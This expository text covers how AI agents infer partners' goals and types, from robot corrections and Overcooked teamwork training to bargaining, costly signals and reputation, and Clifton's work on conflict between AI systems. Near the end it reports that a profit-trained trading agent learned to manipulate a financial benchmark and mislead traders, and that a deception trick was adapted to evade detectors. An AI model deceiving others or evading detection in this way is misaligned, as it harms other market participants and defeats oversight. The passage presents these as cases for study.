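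Bobu and colleagues' robot first measures how efficient the push was by comparing the person's effort with the smallest effort that would have had the same effect on the goals in its model. Suppose a person pushes with 10 newtons, mostly sideways, and lowers the cup only as much as a 2-newton push straight down would have. Effort is the square of the force, so the person used 100 units where 4 would have been enough, and the goals in the model don't explain the other 96. The estimated *β* is inversely proportional to this excess. A downward push of 2.1 newtons with the same effect would have an excess of only 0.41, and a *β* more than 200 times as high.

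The robot then scales down what it learns according to how likely it is that one of its listed goals explains the push. If that is very unlikely, it keeps its old goals.

In a study with 12 people, when a correction concerned an unlisted goal, this robot ended up closer to the path they were trying to teach than an ordinary learner did. When the goal was listed, the two did about equally well. People also reported less unwanted learning with this robot, but they didn't rate it significantly better at doing the task as they wanted. This makes sense because a robot that ignores a push about the angle of the cup does no new damage but leaves the cup at the wrong angle.

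The robot's confidence can also be too high or too low. Bobu and colleagues asked people to guide the arm so that the cup stayed away from their bodies, which was not a listed goal. Some of the paths also happened to avoid a laptop, which was a listed goal, and from one of these the robot concluded with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. The nearest wrong explanation fit well enough, as it did with the driver who yields 85% of the time. In another test the goal was listed, but people lowered the cup gradually, whereas the formula's ideal path went straight down to the table. Their demonstrations looked like noise until the robot combined all 12.

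### How much a wrong model of rationality matters

Some errors in a robot's model of a person are fairly harmless. If someone chooses tea over coffee 73% of the time, a robot that assumes a *β* of 1 infers that they value tea about 1 unit more than coffee, since ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1. If the person's real *β* is 0.5, the true difference is about 2, so the robot underestimates the preference but still gets its direction right.

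The same example shows why a perfectly rational person isn't ideal for a robot trying to learn that person's preferences. Someone who chose tea every time would reveal that they prefer tea, but not how strongly.

Mistakes about the kind of error people make are worse. In one example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a short-sighted person takes a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a better one farther away. A robot that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the distant reward can't be much better, while a robot that knows the person is short-sighted can allow for it. Across randomly generated tasks and a driving task, assuming noisy rationality when people erred in some other way harmed the inference far more than the errors themselves did.

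The robot can also be wrong about which options the person had. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper picks a product in flashy packaging because they had no real chance to judge the cheaper one. A robot that assumes they compared both infers that they like flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, given the person's true goals, their choice is the worst of the options the robot thinks they had, so the robot moves towards the opposite of what they want. Other mistakes about the options do much less damage, which suggests that designers who can't get the options right could at least choose assumptions whose errors do less harm.

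Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) showed in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, a robot with a nearly correct model of a person can still get that person's goals badly wrong. They proved that when actions can vary continuously, for any set of observations there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, yet the squared error in the robot's estimate of their goals can exceed half of the largest possible value. But the proof relies on a very odd person, whose behaviour departs from the model at precisely the actions the robot happened to record.

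Hong and colleagues also proved a more encouraging result, which holds if the logarithm of each action's probability is a sufficiently curved, concave function of the reward. Roughly, this means that an action which loses appeal as some reward grows can't regain it as the reward grows further. Then

expected squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/*c*) × average divergence between the person's behaviour and the model,

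where *c* measures the curvature and the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used earlier for drivers. Halving the model's divergence from real behaviour therefore halves the limit on the error.

The limit can be too loose to show that a particular robot is safe. For short-sighted people, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence using the discount factor that people apply to later rewards. With five possible actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed factor of 0.9 and a true one of 0.8, the bound is 50. Yet a divergence of only 0.18 between the merging car's "courteous" type and the real driver was enough to cause crashes.

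Hong and colleagues' experiments turned out better than the worst case. In small grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, they gave simulated people false beliefs about how their actions worked. They also made the simulated people in the grid worlds short-sighted. Small errors in the model of these people led to small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers then recorded ten real people playing the landing game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers moved the robot's model from near-perfect play towards the way these people played, its estimate of where they were trying to land steadily improved.

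## Training and testing with many kinds of partner

Most of the methods so far have the agent guess its partner's type while the two interact. Designers can instead train one policy in advance that works with many kinds of partner, so the agent doesn't have to identify its partner's type. The merging car that edges forward follows this approach, because the same action suits nearly every driver. In most tasks the agent has to learn such a policy through practice, and the result depends heavily on which partners it practices with.

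### Agents trained with copies of themselves

The easiest practice partner to obtain is a copy of the agent itself. Training with such copies, called *self-play*, has produced programs that play Go and StarCraft impressively against human experts without playing humans in training. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested whether self-play also produces good teammates. They built a simplified version of Overcooked in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it for 20 points.

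The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens. They split the recordings in half and trained one network on each half to imitate the players. One imitation served as a practice partner, and the other stood in for an unfamiliar person in the tests. Self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves, but with the stand-in they struggled to match even an agent that simply imitated human players. An agent that had practised with the first imitation did much better with the stand-in.

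Self-play works better in competitive games than in cooperative ones because an opponent's mistakes only help the agent. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an agent picks a move that should earn it 3 points and gets 7 when its opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative version, the agent aims for 8 points because it expects its partner to do the same, and gets 1 when the partner does something else.

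Agents trained with copies of themselves also develop habits that nobody else shares. In effect, their list of possible partner types contains only themselves. In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only one of the two pots, so they waited there for soup while the human filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they expected everyone to walk in the same direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

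Sixty people then played with the agents online. The agent that had practised with an imitation scored significantly higher overall. It was ahead in three kitchens and about level with the best of the others in two. The gap was smaller than in simulation, and Carroll and colleagues think this is because people learned to work around the agents' habits.

Practising with the imitations may have helped only because they behave more randomly than trained agents do, which exposed the agent to more situations. Carroll and colleagues doubt this explanation, because a planning program that could handle any situation also did badly with the stand-in. But they did not rule it out, and if it is right, varied partners could replace human data.

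### Varied partners

Carroll and colleagues also trained a population of agents together, but these agents worked no better with people than agents trained by self-play. They all had the same network design and had adapted to each other, so they probably offered little variety as training partners.

Later methods deliberately vary the training partners, and *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for ad hoc teamwork, includes several of these methods. *Fictitious co-play* trains teams from different random starting points and keeps their half-trained versions, so the agent practises with beginners as well as experts. Other methods search for teams whose members work well together but badly with outsiders, so that each team requires a different response from the agent.

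An agent with a memory can use one policy for all partners and still learn to respond to what each partner has done so far. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) studied this in Overcooked with partners who differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and served soup. The agent could decide which of the two jobs its partner did. With new partners, it did better than both an agent without a memory and one that had trained with a single partner.

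A simple classifier could read the partner's speeds from the network's internal activity, although the network had not been explicitly trained to represent them, and the classifier became more accurate as the game went on. It did much worse when the agent could not choose its partner's job. The network seems to have learned something like a type because this was useful for choosing the job.

However, the new partners differed from the training partners only in degree. Partners paused for 1 to 9 steps between actions in training and for 0 to 10 in the tests.

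### Worst-case utility and worst-case regret

An agent that has practised with many partners may do well on average and still fail badly with one of them. Two measures focus on such failures. *Worst-case utility* is the agent's lowest score with any partner. *Worst-case regret* is the largest gap between the agent's score with a partner and the best score achievable with that partner.

The two measures can favour different policies:

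| | Score with partner X | Score with partner Y | Worst-case utility | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 10 | 2 | | |
| Policy A | 9 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Policy B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

B is better on worst-case utility because it never scores below 2, but A is better on worst-case regret. A never falls more than 2 points short of the best possible score with a given partner, while B falls 8 points short with partner X.

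*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) recommends maximising worst-case utility when the score must not fall below some threshold, as in surgery. Minimising regret avoids decisions that turn out far worse than the best available one. The right criterion for the example depends on what a score of 0 means. A is the sensible choice if it means that dinner is late, and B is the sensible choice if it means that somebody gets hurt.

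An agent with low regret can still be unsafe. If every possible agent would injure a certain kind of user, an agent that injures that user has zero regret. This is reasonable when comparing two policies, since neither could have done better, but the designers should not release either one to such users. Worst-case utility is the same for a good policy and a useless one if some partner, like the person who walks away from the table, makes every plan fail.

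### Training with the hardest mix of partners

Training with a population usually means drawing partners from it with equal probability. Villin and colleagues instead look for the mix of partners that is hardest for the agent, an approach called *minimax-Bayes*. Training starts with equal shares. After each round, the method gives a larger share to partners with whom the agent scores badly (or has high regret), and the agent then trains with the new mix. The prior calculated earlier from a loss table also guards against a worst case, but it sets the agent's beliefs rather than its mix of training partners.

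Suppose the agent can only choose between policies A and B, possibly at random, and partner X makes up a share *w* of its practice. The average regret is 2 − *w* for policy A and 8*w* for policy B. Both equal about 1.78 when *w* is 2/9. This is the hardest mix of partners, because with any other mix one of the policies would have a lower regret. The agent does best by playing A eight times in nine, which gives it a regret of about 1.78 with either partner, slightly less than the 2 it risks by always playing A.

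For worst-case utility, the hardest mix is partner Y alone. The agent then plays B and never practises with X, so it cannot learn that it could score more than 2 with that partner.

Villin and colleagues saw this happen in a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players scored 4 points if they both cooperated and 1 if they both betrayed. If only one betrayed, the betrayer scored 5 and the other player 0. The agent practised with nine simple strategies, then met 512 slight variations on them. In a second experiment, it practised in two Overcooked-style kitchens with ten artificial cooks, who differed in the weight they gave to penalties and to their teammates' rewards. It then met cooks from a second population of ten, produced the same way from a different random start.

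The table gives the scores with the new partners:

| Training method | Dilemma: average | Dilemma: lowest | Dilemma: largest regret | Cooking: average | Cooking: lowest | Cooking: largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest mix for utility | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 196 | 66 | 266 |
| Hardest mix for regret | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 | 172 | 65 | 248 |
| Equal shares | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 | 151 | 34 | 327 |
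| Self-play | 6.49 | 0.86 | 9.65 | 117 | 7 | 368 |

In the dilemma, training for worst-case utility produced an agent that mostly betrays, because its hardest partner always betrays. The agent secures at least 3 points against any partner, but it never learned what to do with a cooperative one. Its largest regret, 9, equals the points a player loses when both sides betray for three rounds instead of cooperating.

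In the kitchens, training for utility gave the highest average and the highest minimum. Part of that advantage may come from faster learning rather than greater caution. Even alongside the cooks it had trained with, this agent averaged 267 points, compared with 210 for the agent trained on equal shares, although training on equal shares directly optimises that average. Villin and colleagues suggest that shifting the mix of partners works like a curriculum, keeping the agent practising what it has not yet mastered.

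The guarantee on the agent's worst case covers only its practice partners. Its lowest score was 225 (about 11 soups) with those partners and 66 (about three soups) with the new cooks, even though the same procedure produced both groups.

Villin and colleagues do prove a limit for new partners who resemble a practice partner. If the two partners' action probabilities never differ by more than *ε* in total, the agent's score with the new one can be lower by at most

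*ε* × *T*² × *r* / 2,

where *T* is the number of rounds and *r* is the largest reward in one round. In the dilemma *ε* was 0.5, so a new partner might cooperate only 75% of the time where a practice partner always does. The limit is then 0.5 × 9 × 5 / 2 = 11.25 points. Since the guaranteed minimum was only 3 points to begin with, the limit promises nothing in this case, and it grows with the square of the game's length.

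### Generating partners that expose weaknesses

A fixed population may simply lack the partners who would cause trouble. ROTATE, the method from Wang and colleagues that creates teammates during training, repeats three steps:

1. It freezes the agent and trains a new teammate with whom the agent has high regret. To measure this, it also trains an ideal partner for that teammate.
2. It adds the teammate to a library of all the earlier ones.
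3. It trains the agent with teammates drawn at random from the library.

The library keeps the agent from forgetting how to work with earlier teammates. Without it, the agent did worse in five of six tasks.

Generating teammates only to maximise regret tends to produce saboteurs. Suppose one possible teammate earns the team 5 points whatever the agent does, while another earns it at most 1 point, and 0 if the agent makes a mistake. Only the second can cause regret, so the generator will always choose it, even though it is nearly useless.

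ROTATE therefore maximises regret plus *λ* times the best score achievable with the teammate. The first teammate is now worth 5*λ* and the second at most 1 + *λ*, so the generator prefers the first whenever *λ* is above 1/4. More generally, Wang and colleagues prove that a teammate who maximises this sum can achieve, with an ideal partner, at least

(*λ* × highest + lowest) / (*λ* + 1).

Here "highest" is the best score any teammate could reach with an ideal partner, and "lowest" is the worst score any teammate could force on the current agent. If these are 10 and 0, setting *λ* to 4 guarantees that teammates are capable of scoring at least 8 points.

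A teammate can play excellently with its ideal partner from the start of the game, yet become useless in any situation that only the agent would get into. Wang and colleagues describe a robot cook that works well but stops for the rest of the game if anyone comes too close. The robot counts as competent because its ideal partner keeps away. ROTATE closes this loophole by also measuring regret and competence from situations that come up partway through games with the agent.

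They checked this in a five-round game that either player could end at any time, at a loss to both. Maximising regret from the start of the game produced teammates that were almost certain to end it in over a third of the possible situations, while ROTATE's teammates almost never did.

Wang and colleagues then compared ROTATE with six other methods in a foraging game and five Overcooked kitchens, using 9 to 13 new teammates per task. ROTATE had the highest average in every task but one. The table shows three of the tasks, with the strongest rival overall (CoMeDi, which also generates varied teammates) and a method whose generator simply tries to make the agent score as little as possible:

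| Task | ROTATE | CoMeDi | Score-minimising generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging (share of food collected) | 89.5% | 85.8% | 19.0% |
| Kitchen where neither cook can serve alone | 107.0 | 103.5 | 36.3 |
| Kitchen where each cook can work alone | 251.7 | 168.3 | 258.6 |

Villin and colleagues' agent did best when it trained for worst-case utility. This is compatible with the last column because their method could only choose among existing cooks, all of whom had learned to make soup. A generator that can invent teammates invents saboteurs, and the agent learns little from them. Expecting no help does little harm in the kitchen where each cook has everything they need, and the score-minimising generator came out slightly ahead there.

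ROTATE's agent also had the highest worst-case score in five of the six tasks, but with its hardest teammate it reached only 34% to 79% of the best known score, depending on the task. No rival did significantly better in any kitchen when paired with imitations of the people in Carroll and colleagues' recordings, but Wang and colleagues did not test the agent with real people.

*JaxAHT* compared methods more strictly, giving each the same amount of practice and trying up to 140 combinations of settings for each method on each task. ROTATE, CoMeDi and fictitious co-play were the strongest, and each came first in at least one of the five tasks. Fictitious co-play is by far the simplest of the three, and it had done worse in earlier comparisons. Some of those comparisons may have partly measured how carefully researchers had tuned each method.

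The benchmark can also underestimate regret. It measures regret against an estimated best possible score with each partner, which comes from an agent trained with that partner alone. Some partners are hard to learn from, so agents trained with many partners sometimes beat this reference score. The researchers can raise it whenever an agent exceeds it, but they can't tell how far it still is from the true maximum.

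This may be why choosing training cases by regret sometimes works less well in practice. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) compared choosing an agent's training cases by its score with choosing them by its regret. Choosing by score led to better teamwork with an imitation of a human in all five test kitchens.

### Testing an agent before use

The gap between 225 and 66 points in Villin and colleagues' kitchens shows why designers need to test an agent with partners it did not meet in training. If the designers also use those partners to choose the agent's settings, they will pick settings that happen to suit that group, so they need a second withheld group. *JaxAHT* uses separate groups for training, choosing settings and the final test.

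The partners withheld for testing should also be of a different kind from those used in training. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, recorded games with partners that had learned to play, then tested their agents with partners that followed handwritten rules. The agents used transformers, the type of network behind language models, and were supposed to adapt to each partner using the record of their games so far. This approach works well in single-agent tasks, but here the agents often scored lower than agents acting at random, and they showed no clear improvement as they saw more of their partner.

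Mon-Williams and colleagues' agent also relied only on its memory, and it adapted well. The results may differ because the partners varied only in speed in one study and in their whole approach in the other. But Jing and colleagues' agents also learned from recordings rather than from their own practice, and they saw only part of the kitchen, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these differences matters most.

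A small test group can miss a dangerous type. If the agent fails with one partner in 20, a random sample of 13 partners will include none of the partners it fails with about half the time. It takes 59 partners to bring that chance below 5%. Choosing varied test partners is more efficient, but only if the designers can imagine the type that causes the trouble. For the merging car, a good test group would include the driver who yields 85% of the time, one who yields reliably and then stops yielding, and one who slows down and then goes ahead anyway. If the agent is supposed to notice unfamiliar partners and fall back on a safer plan, the test should check that too.

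Partners can also change during a test. Mon-Williams and colleagues replaced some partners halfway through a game with others who had the opposite strengths. Real people learn but imitations of them do not, so once an agent is safe enough to test with people, tests with imitations cannot replace tests with people.

An agent's overall score may not show which kind of mistake it makes. Taylor-Davies and colleagues therefore count over-collaborative choices, such as waiting for help that never comes, separately from under-collaborative ones. In a foraging game, their agent earned much more than its rivals and pursued worthwhile goals over 90% of the time, but it was slightly more likely than the rivals to ignore a shared goal.

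Errors should also be weighted by the harm they do. Suppose two cars each meet 1,000 drivers, each either courteous or assertive. The first car wrongly merges 5 times and needlessly waits 100 times, while the second wrongly merges 20 times and needlessly waits 10 times. A wrong merge loses 13.70 points on average and a needless wait loses 0.58. The second car therefore loses about 280 points and the first about 127, even though the second makes only 30 errors and the first makes 105.

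### Inferring types or training without them

An agent trained without explicit types still has the problem of unlisted types, because its practice partners act as a list. A car that has practised only with courteous and assertive drivers might well learn to merge after seeing a few yields, as a car with those two types on its list would. It would then make the same mistake with the 85% driver.

One advantage of explicit types is that the car's designers can read its predictions, test whether they fit, and add a type when they don't. A trained policy outputs only actions, so it may give no sign that a partner is unfamiliar. Tisnikar and colleagues also point out that an agent can reuse explicit models. A household robot that has learned that a person can't lift heavy objects can use this when helping with laundry as well as boxes, while a policy trained for moving boxes has to start again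 with the laundry.

An explicit model can do harm, however, if the agent trusts it too much. Carroll and colleagues built two imitations of human players in the same way, but from different games. They gave a planning program one imitation as its model, then paired it with the other, and the program got stuck in loops. An agent that had merely practised with the first imitation coped much better with the second.

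Much depends on how far the best response varies from partner to partner. In an example from Wang and colleagues, two agents each grab one of two objects at the same moment and succeed only if they choose different ones. One possible teammate always takes the first object and another always takes the second. No single policy works with both, and an agent that knows nothing about its teammate can succeed at most half the time. If they play again, an agent with a memory can succeed from the second round on, but only by working out which teammate it has. In other situations one response works with almost every partner, as edging forward does with other drivers.

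*JaxAHT* compared a plain learning agent with two hybrids, which learn a compact description of the partner from its behaviour and feed it into the policy. In Overcooked, where one cook may need to fetch onions while the other serves, the better hybrid clearly beat the plain agent. In foraging, all three did about equally well. In a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, the hybrids did much worse than the plain agent, perhaps because learning to describe the partner interfered with learning to play.

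A learned model of the partner helps an agent more when the partner's goals are hard to see. Taylor-Davies and colleagues gave their agent a clue to its partner's goals, varied how noisy the clue was, and compared versions of the agent with and without such a model. The model raised the average score by 5.5% when the clue was clear, by 95.2% when it was very noisy, and by 142.6% when there was no clue.

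Carroll and colleagues also suggest adding several models of people to the population the agent practises with. None of these models has to be accurate as long as together they cover the ways people behave.

A designer could also keep a broadly trained policy as a fallback. The agent would play a best response while its partner fits a listed type, and switch to the broad policy when a test rejects every listed type. This suits tasks like cooking, where a mistake delays the soup and the maximin plan may be to expect no help. The merging car should still fall back on waiting or edging forward, because a policy that does well with most drivers can lose 20 points with the next one.

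## Partners with a reason to hide their type

The drivers, cooks and pedestrians in most of the earlier examples behave the same way whatever anyone believes about them. Other partners gain if the agent misjudges them, and they can choose their actions to mislead it, as Harsanyi's low-cost firm did when it priced like a high-cost one. A test of fit won't expose a good imitation, because the imitated type fits the behaviour. Limiting exploitability caps what an imitator can gain but doesn't reveal its type.

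### Bargaining over 100 points

Fighting destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so some settlement would nearly always be better for both. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives two main reasons why rational states go to war anyway. A state knows things about its own strength and willingness to fight that its opponent doesn't, and it often gains by misrepresenting them. States may also be unable to commit to keeping a deal.

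A numerical example illustrates the first reason. Two sides, A and B, dispute 100 points. If they fight, each has a 50% chance of winning all 100. Whoever wins, fighting takes 10 points from A, and it takes 10 from B if B is resolute or 40 if B is weak. On average, a fight is therefore worth 40 to A, 40 to a resolute B and 10 to a weak B. A proposes a division, and B accepts if its share is at least what it would get on average from fighting.

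| A leaves B | If B is weak | If B is resolute |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | B accepts, A gets 60 | B accepts, A gets 60 |
| 10 | B accepts, A gets 90 | They fight, A gets 40 on average |

Write *q* for the probability A assigns to B being weak. Leaving B only 10 earns A an average of

*q* × 90 + (1 − *q*) × 40 = 40 + 50*q*.

This beats the safe 60 if *q* is above 0.4.

Suppose A believes that *q* is 0.6 when it is actually 0.2. A leaves B 10 and expects to get 70, but it gets 50 on average, and the two sides fight 80% of the time. If A had left B 40, its maximin plan, it would have got 60 without any fighting.

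A loses just as much from the opposite mistake. If the true figure is 0.6 and A believes it is 0.2, A settles for 60 when it could have averaged 70. In that case, though, nobody fights, and B gets the points that A gives up. When A is too bold, each fight with a resolute B destroys 20 points that the two could have shared.

Fights can happen even when A's beliefs are correct. If A rightly believes that *q* is 0.6, its best offer still leaves B 10, and 40% of the time it meets a resolute B and fights. *War Is in the Error Term* uses this kind of uncertainty to argue, against Fearon, that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. A makes the same offer every time, so whether a fight follows depends on which B it meets. The model can explain why fights occur at a certain rate, but not why a particular encounter did or didn't lead to one.

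### Talk and costly signals

A can't learn B's type just by asking. A weak B gets 40 instead of 10 if A takes it for resolute, so it will claim to be resolute. A resolute B will truthfully make the same claim, so A learns nothing from hearing it. Fearon raises the same question about 1914, asking why German leaders didn't just ask Britain and Russia what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia. Someone who falsely tells a chatbot that they are a doctor takes advantage of the same problem, since a liar can make the claim as easily as a real doctor can.

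Economists call this *pooling*, meaning that different types act alike. Fearon proves that in a model like this one, if B's announcements are free, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war stays the same. (This leaves aside equilibria in which A chooses its demand at random.)

In *separating* behaviour, different types act differently, so an observer can tell them apart. This lasts only if the weak type would lose by copying the resolute one. Suppose the two sides can agree on only two divisions, which leave B either 50 or 20 points. A leaves 50 to a B it believes to be resolute and 20 to one it believes to be weak. Convincing A that it is resolute is then worth 30 points to a weak B, but only 10 to a resolute B, which would otherwise fight and get 40. (If the divisions left B 40 or 10 instead, a resolute B would gain nothing by convincing A.)

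To separate the two types here, a signal has to reduce the weak type's payoff more than the resolute type's. A signal that reduces both equally, such as publicly burning money, would have to take away at least 30 to deter a weak B from sending it, but a resolute B won't give up more than 10.

Running a risk of war can separate weak Bs from resolute ones. Suppose B can mobilise its army, which starts a fight by accident with probability *r*. Fighting instead of receiving 50 loses a weak B 40 points and a resolute B only 10. A weak B that mobilises therefore loses 40*r* points on average, which is more than the 30 it hopes to gain if *r* is above 0.75. When *r* is just above 0.75, a resolute B loses about 7.5 points on average by mobilising but gains 10. Only resolute Bs then mobilise, so A can tell which type it is facing.

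But three quarters of the resolute Bs end up in a war that their signal started. If 60% of all Bs are weak, the signal still reduces fights from 40% of encounters to 30%. If only 20% are weak and A knows it, without the signal A would leave every B 50 and nobody would fight. With the signal, 60% of encounters end in a fight. Fearon likewise concludes that costly signals don't generally remove the risk of war by miscalculation and may increase it.

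### How a doubtful reputation keeps the peace

Imitation can also benefit both sides. Suppose two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier (4 for betraying a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual betrayal and 1 for being betrayed), and both know how many rounds there will be. Each does best to betray in the last round. Nothing either does in the round before can change that, so they betray then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Yet people in experiments often cooperate for a while in such games.

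Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982) that a small doubt about one player's type is enough to explain cooperation between selfish players. Suppose Bob thinks there is a small probability *δ* that Ann can only play *tit-for-tat*, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying Bob's previous move. Ann is in fact an ordinary selfish player. If she betrays Bob when tit-for-tat would cooperate, he learns that she is selfish, and both betray for the rest of the game.

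Let *δ* be 10%, with 100 rounds to go. If Ann betrays now, she gets at most 2 points more than she would from mutual betrayal to the end. If she keeps acting like tit-for-tat, Bob has a reason to cooperate, because a 10% chance of 100 cooperative rounds is worth more to him than the single point he risks. Ann keeps up the act because the inequalities in the proof guarantee her at least 3.8 points more than mutual betrayal if she does.

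With these payoffs, the general result is that neither player betrays while more than

3 + 8/*δ*

rounds remain, whatever the length of the game. (It covers equilibria for which no other equilibrium is at least as good for both players and better for one.) For a *δ* of 10% this comes to 83 rounds, so in a game of 1,000 rounds they cooperate for more than the first 900. For a *δ* of 1% it comes to 803. The formula is also pessimistic. If Ann were certain to play tit-for-tat, it would still allow for betrayals in the last 11 rounds, when Bob would in fact betray only in the last.

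Bob learns nothing about Ann's type while they cooperate, because both of her possible types behave identically. His belief that she plays tit-for-tat stays at 10% for hundreds of rounds. If a type-based agent in his place considered only tit-for-tat and a player who always betrays, it would be certain after one cooperative move that Ann plays tit-for-tat, and it would not expect her betrayal near the end.

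Kreps and colleagues describe a case in which Ann and Bob cooperate even though Bob knows that Ann is selfish, because she isn't sure that he knows. She pretends to be unselfish in the hope of deceiving him, and he plays along because he does better that way. Cooperation breaks down early only if her selfishness is *common knowledge*, which means that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on through all of Harsanyi's layers.

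Whether doubt about a player's type leads to cooperation depends on what the unusual type is. If the only unusual type is a player who prefers mutual cooperation to betraying a cooperator, doubt about just one player doesn't produce cooperation. If each player has this doubt about the other, they can cooperate until near the end of the game, but there are also equilibria in which they don't. Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation model experimentally in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it seemed to predict behaviour well.

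Reputation can also encourage fighting. In the first version of the bargaining example, a weak B gets 10 whether it accepts A's low offer or fights. If fighting A persuades a later opponent to leave B 40 instead of 10, B gains 30 points by fighting. Even a real fight may therefore reveal little about B's resolve.

### Bargaining between AI systems

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) sets out a research agenda for preventing conflict between advanced AI systems, drawing partly on work like Fearon's. In a later essay, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton asks whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across the board, would have the same problem. Clifton argues that, apart from a few implausible cases, there are only three reasons why agents that maximise expected utility end up in conflicts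 they would all rather avoid: they have private information and a reason not to disclose it, they can't commit to a peaceful deal, or they fail to coordinate on one.

AI systems might seem well placed to deal with the first two. A program could hand over a copy of itself for inspection, which no general or diplomat can do. Clifton gives three reasons why capable systems might still fight:

- Building a more transparent system takes time, and a developer or AI that stops to do it may fall behind its rivals.
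- The ability to start a destructive conflict may arrive before the ability to inspect an opponent's workings.
- A very complex system's willingness to fight may be impossible to summarise, so that an opponent could discover it only by running expensive simulations.

A spiteful agent counts its opponent's losses as partly its own gain, so it loses less by fighting and accepts fewer settlements. Clifton worries that training could produce such agents by accident, for example if it rewards them for beating others rather than for their own score.

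*Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* adds that aligning each system with its own developers isn't enough to prevent conflict. As the bargaining example shows, bargaining can fail even when A and B are both loyal to the people they represent, if those people have opposed interests.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists information asymmetries, where one agent knows something relevant that another doesn't, among seven sources of risk. Current systems often just have trouble communicating well. As systems improve, according to the report, incentives to conceal information will probably become the bigger obstacle. More capable AI may not solve this by default, because an agent gambling on its partner's type is already doing the best it can with what it knows.

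Most of the evidence so far comes from small experiments. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) cites a 2017 experiment in which a negotiating agent trained by trial and error failed to reach agreement with people more often than one trained to imitate people. The Cooperative AI Foundation's report describes a trading agent that was trained only to make a profit and learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, which misled other traders about the market. In another study, a known trick for misleading traders could be adapted to get past improved detectors, but it then worked less well. Such detectors help even when they miss the deception, because imitating an honest trader makes the trick less effective.

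The report also warns that practising against too narrow a range of tactics could make negotiators catastrophically overconfident when the stakes are high. In the bargaining example, A might have met mostly weak opponents and so use a *q* of 0.6 when it should be 0.2.

### Verified disclosure

If B could prove its type, A would no longer have to guess. Suppose a resolute B can let inspectors in, and A leaves it slightly more than 40 if it does. A can then conclude that any B that refuses inspection is weak. With several levels of resolve, the most resolute prove their type first. The most resolute of those left then want to set themselves apart from the rest, and so on until only the weakest have stayed silent. Economists call this *unravelling*.

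Who gains from it depends on what A believed before:

| Share of Bs that are weak (A knows it) | Fights without proof | Fights with proof | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | None | Rises from 70 to about 78 | Stays at about 22 |
| 20% | None | None | Rises from 60 to about 66 | Falls from 40 to about 34 |

In the second row there was no fighting to prevent, so the possibility of proof only exposes weak Bs, who had been getting 40 because A couldn't tell them from strong ones. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies disclosure where, as here, the other side would use what it learns to leave the discloser with the bare minimum. It finds that in some equilibria the discloser can be worse off than if it had been unable to disclose anything.

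Unravelling also stops if proof is impossible or too burdensome, or if it reveals something else. In an example from DiGiovanni and Clifton, a country has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors who come to assess its army will also learn which. Suppose B is that country, and A gains 5 points and B loses 15 if A makes a surprise attack on the right place, while A loses more than 5 if it guesses wrong. A wouldn't attack without knowing where the weak point is. But a resolute B that allows inspection and settles for 40 would lose 15 to the surprise attack and end up with 25, so it prefers to keep the inspectors out and fight for an average of 40.

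### Conditional disclosure

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that B disclose its type only to an opponent that has already committed to an agreed settlement, including a promise not to exploit whatever else it learns. A and a resolute B could then split the 100 points evenly, each getting 10 more than they would from fighting.

In the formal version, each player submits a program that can respond to the other players' programs. If every player submits the agreed program, the programs disclose the players' types to each other and carry out the settlement. If one player submits something else, the other programs share information with each other but not with that player, and punish it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that this can sustain any feasible settlement that gives each type of each player at least what it could secure while the others punished it. That includes all the efficient ones, in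 which nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse.

A program that cooperates only with one exact program is fragile, since a harmless difference in the code would set off punishment. They therefore design a second version that runs the other players' programs to see whether they would disclose and cooperate. Two programs that simulate each other could go on forever, so each one cooperates unconditionally with a small probability *ε*. This leaves a little room for cheating, worth at most

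*u* × (1/(1 − *ε*)² − 1),

where *u* is the largest payoff in the game. If *u* is 100 and *ε* is 1%, a cheat gains no more than about 2 points.

The result depends on several strong assumptions. The players must share a common prior, an assumption that ad hoc teamwork had to drop. They must be able to prove their types. Each must also know that the program it was shown is the one the other side will run, which is hard to establish. A program open to inspection may also reveal private information before the agents reach a deal. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that copies of the two agents could inspect each other inside a sealed computer, which would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out more than the agents had agreed.

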